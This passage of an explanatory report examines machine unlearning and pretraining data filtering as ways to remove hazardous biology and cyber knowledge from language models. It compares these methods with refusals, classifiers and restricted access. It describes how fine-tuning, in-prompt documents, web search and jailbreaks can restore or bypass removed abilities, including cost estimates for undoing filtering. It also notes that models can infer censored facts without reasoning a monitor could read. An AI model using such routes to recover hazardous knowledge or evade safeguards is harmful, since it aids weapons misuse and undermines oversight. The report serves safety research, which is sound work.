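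### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A model may also work out a missing fact during training, before any user asks about it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover a fact censored from its training data if hints remained in many separate documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the distances between real cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". One of the five was Paris. Each place had 5,045 examples. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so that no single example revealed the answer.

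They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances or letting it reason in writing. Across ten fine-tuned models and the five places, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time. A model that knew the five cities but not which label belonged to which would score 20 percent. The fine-tuned models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a common food in one of the places over foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one an average probability of 57 percent.

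Another task used biased coins, with each training example showing the result of flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 percent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The researchers could tell which coin a fine-tuned model had trained on from the probabilities it gave to each bias in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

The inference seems to have happened during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the distances into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, it essentially failed to identify the cities. A model may therefore reconstruct dangerous information without writing out any reasoning that someone monitoring it could read. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites related evidence that models can describe a behaviour they have learned from examples.

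However, identifying Paris is easier than discovering a fact that the model was never taught. GPT-3.5's earlier training had covered where Paris is and what people eat there, so the model only had to connect the label to Paris. It also had thousands of examples prepared for that purpose, whereas hints about a weapon would be rarer and mixed with much irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety. That is weak reassurance about today's models, especially since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

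### Forgetting the supporting facts too

If a model can infer a forgotten fact from other facts it knows, a developer could try to remove those facts too. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) calls this deep unlearning. A model has deeply unlearned a fact if nobody can deduce it from the remaining facts using a given set of rules.

They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, such as jobs and birthplaces, and fine-tuned four models on these facts. They also wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. For instance, if a model forgets that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, it can deduce this again from the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father.

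Wu and colleagues then made each model unlearn 55 of the family facts, one at a time. For each fact they looked for minimal sets of facts to remove, meaning sets that block every deduction but would fail to do so if any member stayed. There can be several such sets, just as someone who gives up q can drop either p or "if p then q". They scored an unlearning method on whichever set it came closest to removing:

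recall = facts in the set that the model forgot ÷ all facts in the set

They also measured accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model kept.

Gradient ascent could remove the single target fact with little other damage, but none of the four methods achieved both 80 percent recall and 80 percent accuracy. The best result was for gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77 percent of the other facts when recall was at least 80 percent. That is still a large loss for forgetting one relationship. Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method kept only 7 percent on the same model.

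Even 80 percent recall is a lenient standard. By the definition of a minimal set, one surviving member is enough to restore the target, unless the method happened to remove something else that blocks the deduction. But some of the rules would not hold in real families. One makes a man the child of his wife's parents. No sensible attacker would rely on deductions from such rules, so the test may demand more forgetting than necessary.

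*Do LLMs Really Forget?* used real facts instead of invented families, and tested plausible inference rather than strict rules. For each of two small models, the researchers drew on a large database built partly from Wikipedia and chose 200 facts that the model knew. After unlearning, they collected related facts that the model still accepted, in chains of up to three steps. They then asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly these related facts supported the unlearned one.

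Accounting for related facts lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20 percent in most cases, and by more than 30 percent in over half. One method, SCRUB, scored 0.96 out of 1 on a Llama model when the test considered only the target facts, but 0.66 when o4-mini could also use the related facts. SCRUB also seriously damaged the model's other knowledge, since the altered model gave its original answer to only about 15 percent of questions about neighbouring facts.

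The inferences are not always convincing. One model had forgotten that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. It still accepted that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. Those two facts make the forgotten one plausible but don't prove it. The judge was also given the forgotten fact, and checking whether evidence supports a particular claim is easier than finding the claim. An attacker who didn't know which architects to ask about would find it harder to recover the fact.

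### Cutting as little as possible

Recent work tries to block these inferences with less damage. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a method on two newer and larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts from Harry Potter. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. For each fact to be forgotten, the method searches the model for chains of other facts that imply it, partly by asking the model questions and partly by reading its internal activity for names that its answers leave out. The method then picks a set of facts whose removal would break every chain it has found.

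Many sets would do this, so the method chooses the one in which the model has the least total confidence. Computer scientists call such a set a minimum cut. The choice resembles Gärdenfors's advice to give up the least entrenched beliefs, though he judged entrenchment by usefulness rather than confidence.

Wang and colleagues chose as targets the 100 facts with the most supporting chains, an average of about 32 per fact for Qwen and 28 for Gemma. They compared unlearning the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact they had found, and the targets with a minimum cut. The table gives their results for NPO with a retain term, one of five methods they tried. "Support lost" is the average percentage by which the chains weakened. A chain counts as completely broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong. "Neighbours kept" is the percentage of nearby facts on which the model's answer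 did not change.

| What the model unlearned | Qwen: support lost | Qwen: neighbours kept | Gemma: support lost | Gemma: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 55.5 | 94.8 | 38.7 | 92.6 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 94.7 | 61.3 | 99.9 | 19.6 |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 88.3 | 89.1 | 58.3 | 84.4 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut got most of the benefit of removing everything and kept far more of the neighbouring facts. On Gemma, it left over 40 percent of the support in place. The minimum cut also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods fell from 99 percent for 50 targets to 73 percent for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have missed more of the chains for the additional targets.

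The results also depend on the unlearning methods used. Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods, which often block an answer near the model's output but leave the fact in the weights. They measured success with multiple-choice questions and did not retrain the models to see whether the supporting facts came back. Some of the chains may therefore be hidden rather than broken, in which case a little fine-tuning could restore the supporting facts and, with them, the targets.

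### When a model can look things up

A minimum cut is especially vulnerable to web search because it removes as few facts as possible. If those facts are public, a model with a search tool can find one and combine it with the facts it kept to deduce the target fact. The model may also find the target fact itself online.

Shumailov and colleagues treat information a model can retrieve as part of its knowledge, along with what is in its weights and its prompt. This stretches the word "knowledge", as the case of Ana and her phone showed, but someone who wants help with a weapon can use that help whether the model remembered the information or looked it up.

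Unlearning a fact that anyone can find in a few seconds gives very little protection if the model can search. It may help more when the information is hard to find, or when a novice would not recognise it as important. A model that has lost a skill, such as judging which of three conflicting laboratory procedures to trust, may not regain it by finding all three. The developer of a hosted model can also screen what the search tool returns, but people who run an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool they like.

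Search matters less for some other complaints. If a woman's phone number is on her employer's website, a model can find it there without having kept it in its weights. She may still object to the answer, but her complaint is then closer to the one Costeja González brought against Google.

### What reasoning can't supply

Defenders of unlearning can reply that much hazardous knowledge doesn't follow from anything in a textbook. Someone who knows general chemistry may be able to tell that a reaction is possible without knowing which temperature, supplier or order of steps works in practice. People learn such details by trying things, and sometimes never publish them. If unlearning has actually removed these details from a model, the model can't recover them by reasoning.

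Even when the information does follow, working it out can be unreliable. Suppose a derivation has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole derivation is right only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent

of the time. A novice may be unable to tell a correct result from a wrong one, so making a model derive a procedure that it could once recite is a real obstacle. But the obstacle shrinks quickly as models improve. At 99 percent per step, the derivation is right about 90 percent of the time. People can also pass the facts that an older model has kept to a newer one that reasons better.

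A model can work out removed knowledge more easily when its guesses are easy to check. In cybersecurity, a model can often write an attack, run it on a test machine and try again when it fails, so it can find by trial and error what it can't deduce. In biology, a wrong guess may waste weeks of laboratory work and materials that are hard to obtain. Unlearning is therefore likely to protect against biological weapons for longer than against cyberattacks, if it removes the practical details and not just the facts that people use to describe them.

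A developer may only be aiming to make dangerous tasks harder. NIST judges a wiped drive by the effort needed to recover the data, and a developer could judge unlearning by how much longer a dangerous task takes with the altered model than with the original. The tests of deep unlearning don't measure this. They show that facts about families, buildings and wizards can survive unlearning when related facts remain in the model, which is a reason to doubt claims that a model can no longer help with a dangerous task.

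## Is it better never to teach a model dangerous material?

Data filtering means leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that there is nothing to unlearn afterwards. By the classical definition of unlearning, it succeeds automatically, because a model trained without the forget set is the retrained reference. But the model may still learn the subject from material the filter missed, or from further training by other people.

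### From a boundary to a trained model

Filtering starts with a decision about what the model should not know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose the biology covered by WMDP. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) were limited to models too small to have dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. This is a hard test because the two subjects are closely related.

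The developer then has to score every document, and there may be hundreds of millions of them. O'Brien and colleagues reduced the computation needed by filtering in two stages. First, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms, and these stayed in the training data. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then estimated whether each remaining document was really about the dangerous topics. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

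A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous documents but also removes more harmless ones. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of the dangerous documents at a threshold where only 44 percent of the documents it flags are dangerous.

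Removing documents leaves less text to train on, so a fair experiment has to make up the difference. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some of the remaining text twice. In one version, they also replaced rejected documents with others that contained the key terms but had passed the classifier, to keep the amount of science in the training data similar.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual words instead of whole documents. In one version, the model reads the medical words but its training ignores how well it predicts them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them. They worked at this level because models can learn from fragments inside unrelated documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from a dataset of English documents, some of which quoted a French sentence.

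After training, the developer tests the model on the target subject and on related subjects. A low WMDP score alone is weak evidence that the filter removed only the dangerous knowledge, because a filter that made the model worse at all science would also lower the score.

### What filtered models don't know

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They compared several classifiers but had no labelled documents to test them on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer WMDP questions to produce harmful documents and ordinary science questions to produce harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was also the best classifier on this test, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. A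 much smaller fine-tuned model did almost as well.

A model trained on data filtered by the small model, with Sonnet as a second check, did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, even though this combination should have worked well. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer can therefore choose a filter that does well in tests and find out only after an expensive training run that it doesn't work.

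The small classifier alone did better. It lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent, so the share of above-chance performance that it removed was

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33 percent

The filtered model's scores on general knowledge, prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. The success was modest, because the unfiltered model knew little of the dangerous material and filtering left two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues left for future work whether fine-tuning could restore the lost third.

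O'Brien and colleagues focused on that question. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each answer.

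On the first test, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models altered with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that disrupts internal activity on dangerous text much as RMU does. On the second, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after training. Another attack, using only ordinary Wikipedia text, quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on what the filtered models knew about dangerous biology, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to revive.

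Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, as the argument about ununlearning predicts. Models with circuit breaking resisted using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

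This weakness can be useful when the model is hosted. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer could leave dangerous biology out of a model's training and let the model consult a library of papers on the subject only when serving approved users.

They also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP documents to include errors and added the rewritten versions to the last stage of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

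### Eighty dollars of fine-tuning

A later study tested filtering on models that read proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids much as a chatbot learns to predict words. Biologists use these models for tasks such as estimating how a mutation would change a protein's function. Most are open-weight, and someone might use one to help design a dangerous virus. For this reason, developers of some biological models already leave viral sequences out of the training data.

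In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They tried four filters, ranging from one that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans to one that removed all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them.

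Filtering worked, and it worked better on larger models. One test measured how well a model's predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory observations. The table shows how much this correlation improved from the smallest model to the largest, with and without a filter that removed all viral proteins.

| Proteins tested | Improvement without filter | Improvement with filter |
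|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The effect varied between virus families, though. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer mainly worried about influenza would have gained very little on this test.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, which restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a processor common in data centres, and cost 47 to 79 dollars. Smaller models cost less to restore.

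Attackers may be able to recover part of the missing ability without viral data. The researchers fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, data the filter had allowed. Its correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the gap with the original unfiltered model. Some of what the filtered model lacked was probably practice at this kind of prediction, which other proteins could supply.

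### Is ten thousand steps a lot?

*Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as a durable safeguard, while the protein study finds that it is not. Much of the disagreement arises because O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with safeguards added after training, which fail much sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues compare it with what an attacker can afford. They estimate that one of the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours on a newer processor and cost around $50.

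O'Brien and colleagues largely accept this point. They say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. But the two groups disagree about how much the 50-dollar attack achieves. Maiwald and colleagues cite it as enough to reverse the filtering, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still substantially resistant when it ended. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, full recovery would cost more than 50 dollars, but perhaps not enough more to deter a serious attacker.

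The attacks also gave the models different amounts of what they had missed. Maiwald and colleagues gave them the same sequences the filter had removed, while O'Brien and colleagues used a separate, much smaller collection of documents. Their filter had rejected about 8 percent of 500 billion tokens, or roughly 42 billion if the rejected documents were of average length, and the attack supplied less than 1 percent of that amount. Much of the rejected text was harmless, but it may have included background that a model needs to understand the rest.

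The choice of test may also matter. WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts, which a model cannot learn from documents that don't contain them. Predicting amino acids is a more general skill, which improves as a model trains on more proteins of the same family.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data, not computation, to be the main obstacle for attackers. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble. Attackers who need protein sequences hardly face this obstacle, because the sequences are mostly in public databases. The obstacle may also be smaller for text than O'Brien and colleagues suggest. If a developer filtered public web pages, an attacker could run a similar filter on the same pages and keep what it rejects. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took a day and a half on 80 processors. At the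 rate Maiwald and colleagues use, those 2,880 processor-hours would cost about 11,500 dollars, which would stop a casual user but not a well-funded group.

Even filtering's advantage over unlearning varies between experiments. The last column of the table shows how many times more fine-tuning it took to undo filtering than to undo a method applied after training. That method was RMU except in *Deep Ignorance*.

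| Study | Weights in the model | What the filter removed | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents on dangerous biology | Over 10 times more |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | 254 million | Articles on biology and related sciences | 7 times more |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical documents | 1.5 times more |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words | 13 times more |

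The last two rows suggest that the precision of the filter matters a great deal. Removing whole documents leaves medical sentences in the documents that pass, which gives a model trained on them a head start in learning medicine. Rathi and Radford also found that an ordinary model needed only about a thirtieth of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest model trained on filtered documents. It needed less than one seven-thousandth to match their largest model trained on text with markers in place of medical words.

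A model may not need to know about dangerous material to recognise and refuse requests for it, although some researchers had worried that it would. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model that had never seen medical words refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model did, without refusing more of the others. It may only have needed to notice that a question was unfamiliar. The model whose training data had been filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

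### Reserving weights to delete later

A filter has to label the data well, because the model learns from whatever the filter misses. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is more tolerant of labeling mistakes. The developer trains the model on all the data, but directs what it learns about one topic into a small set of weights, then deletes those weights at the end.

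*Beyond Data Filtering* tests a version called selective gradient masking, developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Before training, the researchers reserve a few weights in each layer for the unwanted topic. What happens next depends on the label of each piece of text:

- text labelled as the unwanted topic changes only the reserved weights;
- text confidently labelled as something else passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the other weights learn to work without them;
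- text without a clear label trains the whole model in the normal way.

When training ends, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The third group is where the method has its advantage. In one experiment, a small model read children's stories in English and Spanish, and the aim was to remove Spanish. The researchers deliberately left 20 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The fraction that had leaked into the rest of the model was

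965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7 percent

If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The labelled examples probably first make the reserved weights the part of the model that handles Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish then mostly adjusts those weights too, because they already respond to it.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method removed more biology than a strict filter that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and the model kept more of those neighbouring subjects. It was as hard to retrain as the strictly filtered model. However, it learned everything else more slowly, as if 5 or 6 percent of the computation had been wasted.

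*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 800 million weights and a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Switching modules on or off gives 16 combinations from one training run. With filtering, a developer would have to train a separate model for each combination. For the five combinations the researchers compared, filtering took five times as much computation.

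A model's knowledge of a topic can be measured by how far through training an ordinary model reaches the same level. When only half of the data had labels, a filtered model knew as much about the unwanted topics as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training. With modules, the figure was 60 percent. Modules clearly did better than filtering, but either method can leave much of the unwanted knowledge in place when labels are poor.

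In models of up to 5 billion weights, the modules were about as effective at removing knowledge as filtering with complete labels. How long the removal lasts is less clear, because the researchers' fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They also don't know what happens when developers train such a model further to make it a useful assistant. That training could blur the separation between modules.

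With either method, the model still trains on the unwanted data, so deleting the weights afterwards would not answer a complaint about consent.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Unlike filtering and gradient routing, which have to begin before training, distillation can start from a finished model. It trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that it can also turn suppression into something close to removal.

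They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only model. Judging by its outputs, it had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual one learned Korean much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

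A model can behave the same as its retrained reference and still contain what it was supposed to lose. This is a strong reason not to measure the distance between the two models by behaviour alone, which Yoon and colleagues allow.

In practice, a developer who wants to remove Korean has no English-only model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore made a substitute by applying ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model, then trained a fresh student on its outputs. The unlearned teacher still had Korean in its weights, but its outputs gave the student little Korean to learn from. In some cases, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

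The method's success depends on how well the first step works. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make a model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. RMU produced a poor teacher, which got 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems right and 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems. A method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about multiplication and division produced a teacher that got 80 percent and 1.3 percent right. The RMU teacher's student relearned multiplication and division more easily than the other teacher's student.

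Training a fresh student can cost about as much as pretraining. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation from the undamaged version then restores the wanted abilities. A larger α makes the unwanted ability harder to recover, but the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60 to 80 percent as much computation as that retraining and required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

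The results were less impressive on WMDP. The method made Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, slower to relearn dangerous knowledge but lowered its MMLU score by nearly 5 percent. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015 percent of its original training data. A developer with more computing power could test that explanation.

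### Fire extinguishers and fire prevention

Aslam and colleagues complain that unlearning researchers develop ever more sophisticated ways to remove unwanted material from models but say little about keeping it out of the training data. They ask whether Stability AI should have trained Stable Diffusion on a poorly curated collection of images.

For dangerous biology, the evidence largely favors never teaching a model the material. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering the training data added less than 1 percent to training compute, and that its effects lasted longer than those of methods applied afterwards. In the studies that compared model sizes, filtering had a greater effect on larger models, although the largest models in any of these experiments were far smaller than today's leading ones. Researchers have done a good deal of work on prevention since 2025, so the complaint that the field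 neglects it is less fair than it was.

But to keep dangerous material out of training, a developer must know beforehand what will be dangerous. This is feasible for papers on making viruses spread more easily. It is much harder for cyberattacks, because a model that is good at programming may be able to find flaws in software without having read about hacking. Roland and colleagues removed knowledge found in cybersecurity research papers, which is much narrower than the ability to attack a computer.

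Filters also make mistakes, and even a low error rate can leave a lot of dangerous material behind. If a dataset contains a million dangerous documents and the filter catches 98 percent of them, the model still trains on 20,000, almost as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so larger models may need more accurate filters. But Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still work well if they set it to remove more text and trained the model for longer.

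Other problems come to light only after a model has been trained. A woman may withdraw her consent, or scientists may discover that a published method is more dangerous than anyone thought. The developer can filter the data for its next model, but that doesn't change the current one. Stability AI later let artists mark their pictures for exclusion from the training of Stable Diffusion 3. Aslam and colleagues object that this puts the burden on artists, who have to know about the scheme and act in time.

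Filtering also doesn't prevent every kind of bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge.

Developers therefore still need a way to deal with problems they find after training, but the most durable one so far takes a lot of computation. The strongest version of Lee and colleagues' method saves only 20 to 40 percent of the computation needed to retrain on filtered data. Its greater advantage is that the developer needs only a small labelled sample of the unwanted material, rather than every document that contains it.

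## When is unlearning better than refusals, filters and restricted access?

Suppose a developer discovers that a newly trained model can guide people through growing a dangerous virus. Retraining on filtered data would be too slow and expensive. The developer could use unlearning, but could also train the model to refuse, filter prompts and answers, restrict who may use the model, or keep its weights private.

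### What each safeguard changes

| Safeguard | What it changes | Who can undo or avoid it | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The weights, so that the model declines certain requests | Users who find the right prompts, and anyone who can fine-tune the model | Refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous |
| Classifiers | Nothing in the model, since separate programs check its prompts and answers | Users who disguise their requests, and anyone who runs the weights without the classifiers | Blocked requests |
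| Vetted access | Who may use the model or its riskier abilities | Impostors, account thieves and dishonest insiders | Applications, delays, and exclusion of people who don't qualify |
| Withholding the weights | Who has a copy of the model | Anyone who steals the weights | No chance to inspect the model, alter it or run it privately |
| Unlearning | The weights, so that the model does badly on a topic | Anyone who can fine-tune the model, if the information is still there, and anyone who supplies it in a prompt | Worse answers on the topic and related ones |

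Classifiers and vetting work only while the developer controls the weights. Bogen and colleagues note that companies building products with an open-weight model have to add such protections themselves. Someone who wants help with a weapon won't add them. Refusal training stays with the weights when people download them, but a little fine-tuning removes it. Unlearning also stays with the weights, which is its main advantage if it survives fine-tuning better than refusals do.

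Unlearning is also the least selective of these tools. A developer can set a classifier to allow virology requests from an approved virologist and block them from everyone else, but unlearning makes the model worse at virology for all users, including the approved virologist.

### One model under two names

A developer can restrict a dangerous ability without unlearning it, as Anthropic does with its current models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

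Fable's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code that exploits a flaw (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). An older model then answers the user, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic had used a similar arrangement for Fable 5 in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took over the riskier requests and lacked the reasoning ability to complete them.

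*The WMDP Benchmark* proposes a different division, giving ordinary users an unlearned model and approved users the original. Anthropic uses older models in place of the unlearned one, but only for requests that a classifier stops, so someone who asks Fable for help with a spreadsheet gets the strongest model with nothing removed.

Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can also repair a safeguard after release. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier. A jailbreak, or way of getting around a model's safeguards, had prompted US export controls, and the new classifier blocked it in over 99 percent of cases. That figure is little evidence of how well the classifier will block the next jailbreak, but Anthropic can respond to that one too. If Fable had been an open-weight model,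 the repair would not have reached copies that people had already downloaded.

Anthropic has also loosened its safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. If that is right, and the two versions received similar requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary.

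False alarms are hard to avoid when very few requests are dangerous. Suppose 100 out of a million biology requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those but also blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so 99 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. A developer can adjust the classifier without changing the model, whereas undoing excessive unlearning means going back to the original weights or training the model again.

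Anthropic's arrangement is vulnerable to theft. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos, because the classifiers are separate from the model. Unlearning protects fully against theft only if the developer deletes the original model, and then approved users lose the ability too. *The WMDP Benchmark* proposes keeping the original for approved users, but a thief could steal that version.

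### Do two safeguards protect better than one?

Developers can use unlearning alongside other safeguards. *The WMDP Benchmark* recommends it partly as a second defence, for cases where a jailbreak has defeated the model's refusals. Unlearning adds less protection if the two safeguards fail on the same requests.

Take a hypothetical model whose refusals fail against 10 percent of dangerous requests, and suppose that unlearning alone would also fail against 10 percent. The share that gets past both is

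P(both fail) = P(refusals fail) × P(unlearning fails, given that refusals have failed)

If refusals and unlearning each fail on 10 percent of dangerous requests, and their failures are unrelated, only 1 percent of those requests succeed. If the same requests defeat both safeguards, 10 percent succeed, so the unlearning has added nothing. If half of the requests that defeat the refusals also defeat the unlearning, 5 percent succeed.

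Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65 percent. Even two independent safeguards therefore need to be combined with a limit on repeated attempts, such as closing the accounts of people who keep trying.

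Unlearning that trains a model to decline questions is much the same as refusal training, so a prompt that gets around one will often get around the other.

Methods that disrupt a model's internal activity may fail on different prompts from those that defeat refusals. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for extra text that would make Yi-34B, an open-weight model, answer one biology question and one cybersecurity question it had refused. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning with an early version of RMU, the model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours on one processor. Two questions are very little evidence, but later attacks by Diamant and colleagues also recovered far less from Llama 3 8B after RMU than after SimNPO.

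Fine-tuning can reverse both refusal training and most unlearning, because both are changes to the weights. This matters for hosted models too, because some developers let customers fine-tune them. Li and colleagues hoped that unlearning would protect against customers who do this maliciously, but the recovery experiments since then suggest that most methods would not.

Classifiers complement refusal training better than unlearning does, because fine-tuning a model does not change them. But a request that hides its purpose behind an innocent story might get past both classifiers and refusals. Removing the information from the model would still help, because disguising a request does not supply information the model lacks. Unlearning is therefore most valuable as an extra layer when it removes information, but most present methods seem only to suppress it.

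### Removing data and removing abilities

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning is suitable for removing dangerous abilities from models. The interim International AI Safety Report of 2024, as quoted by Bogen and colleagues, said that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including ones that would help people make explosives or biological weapons.

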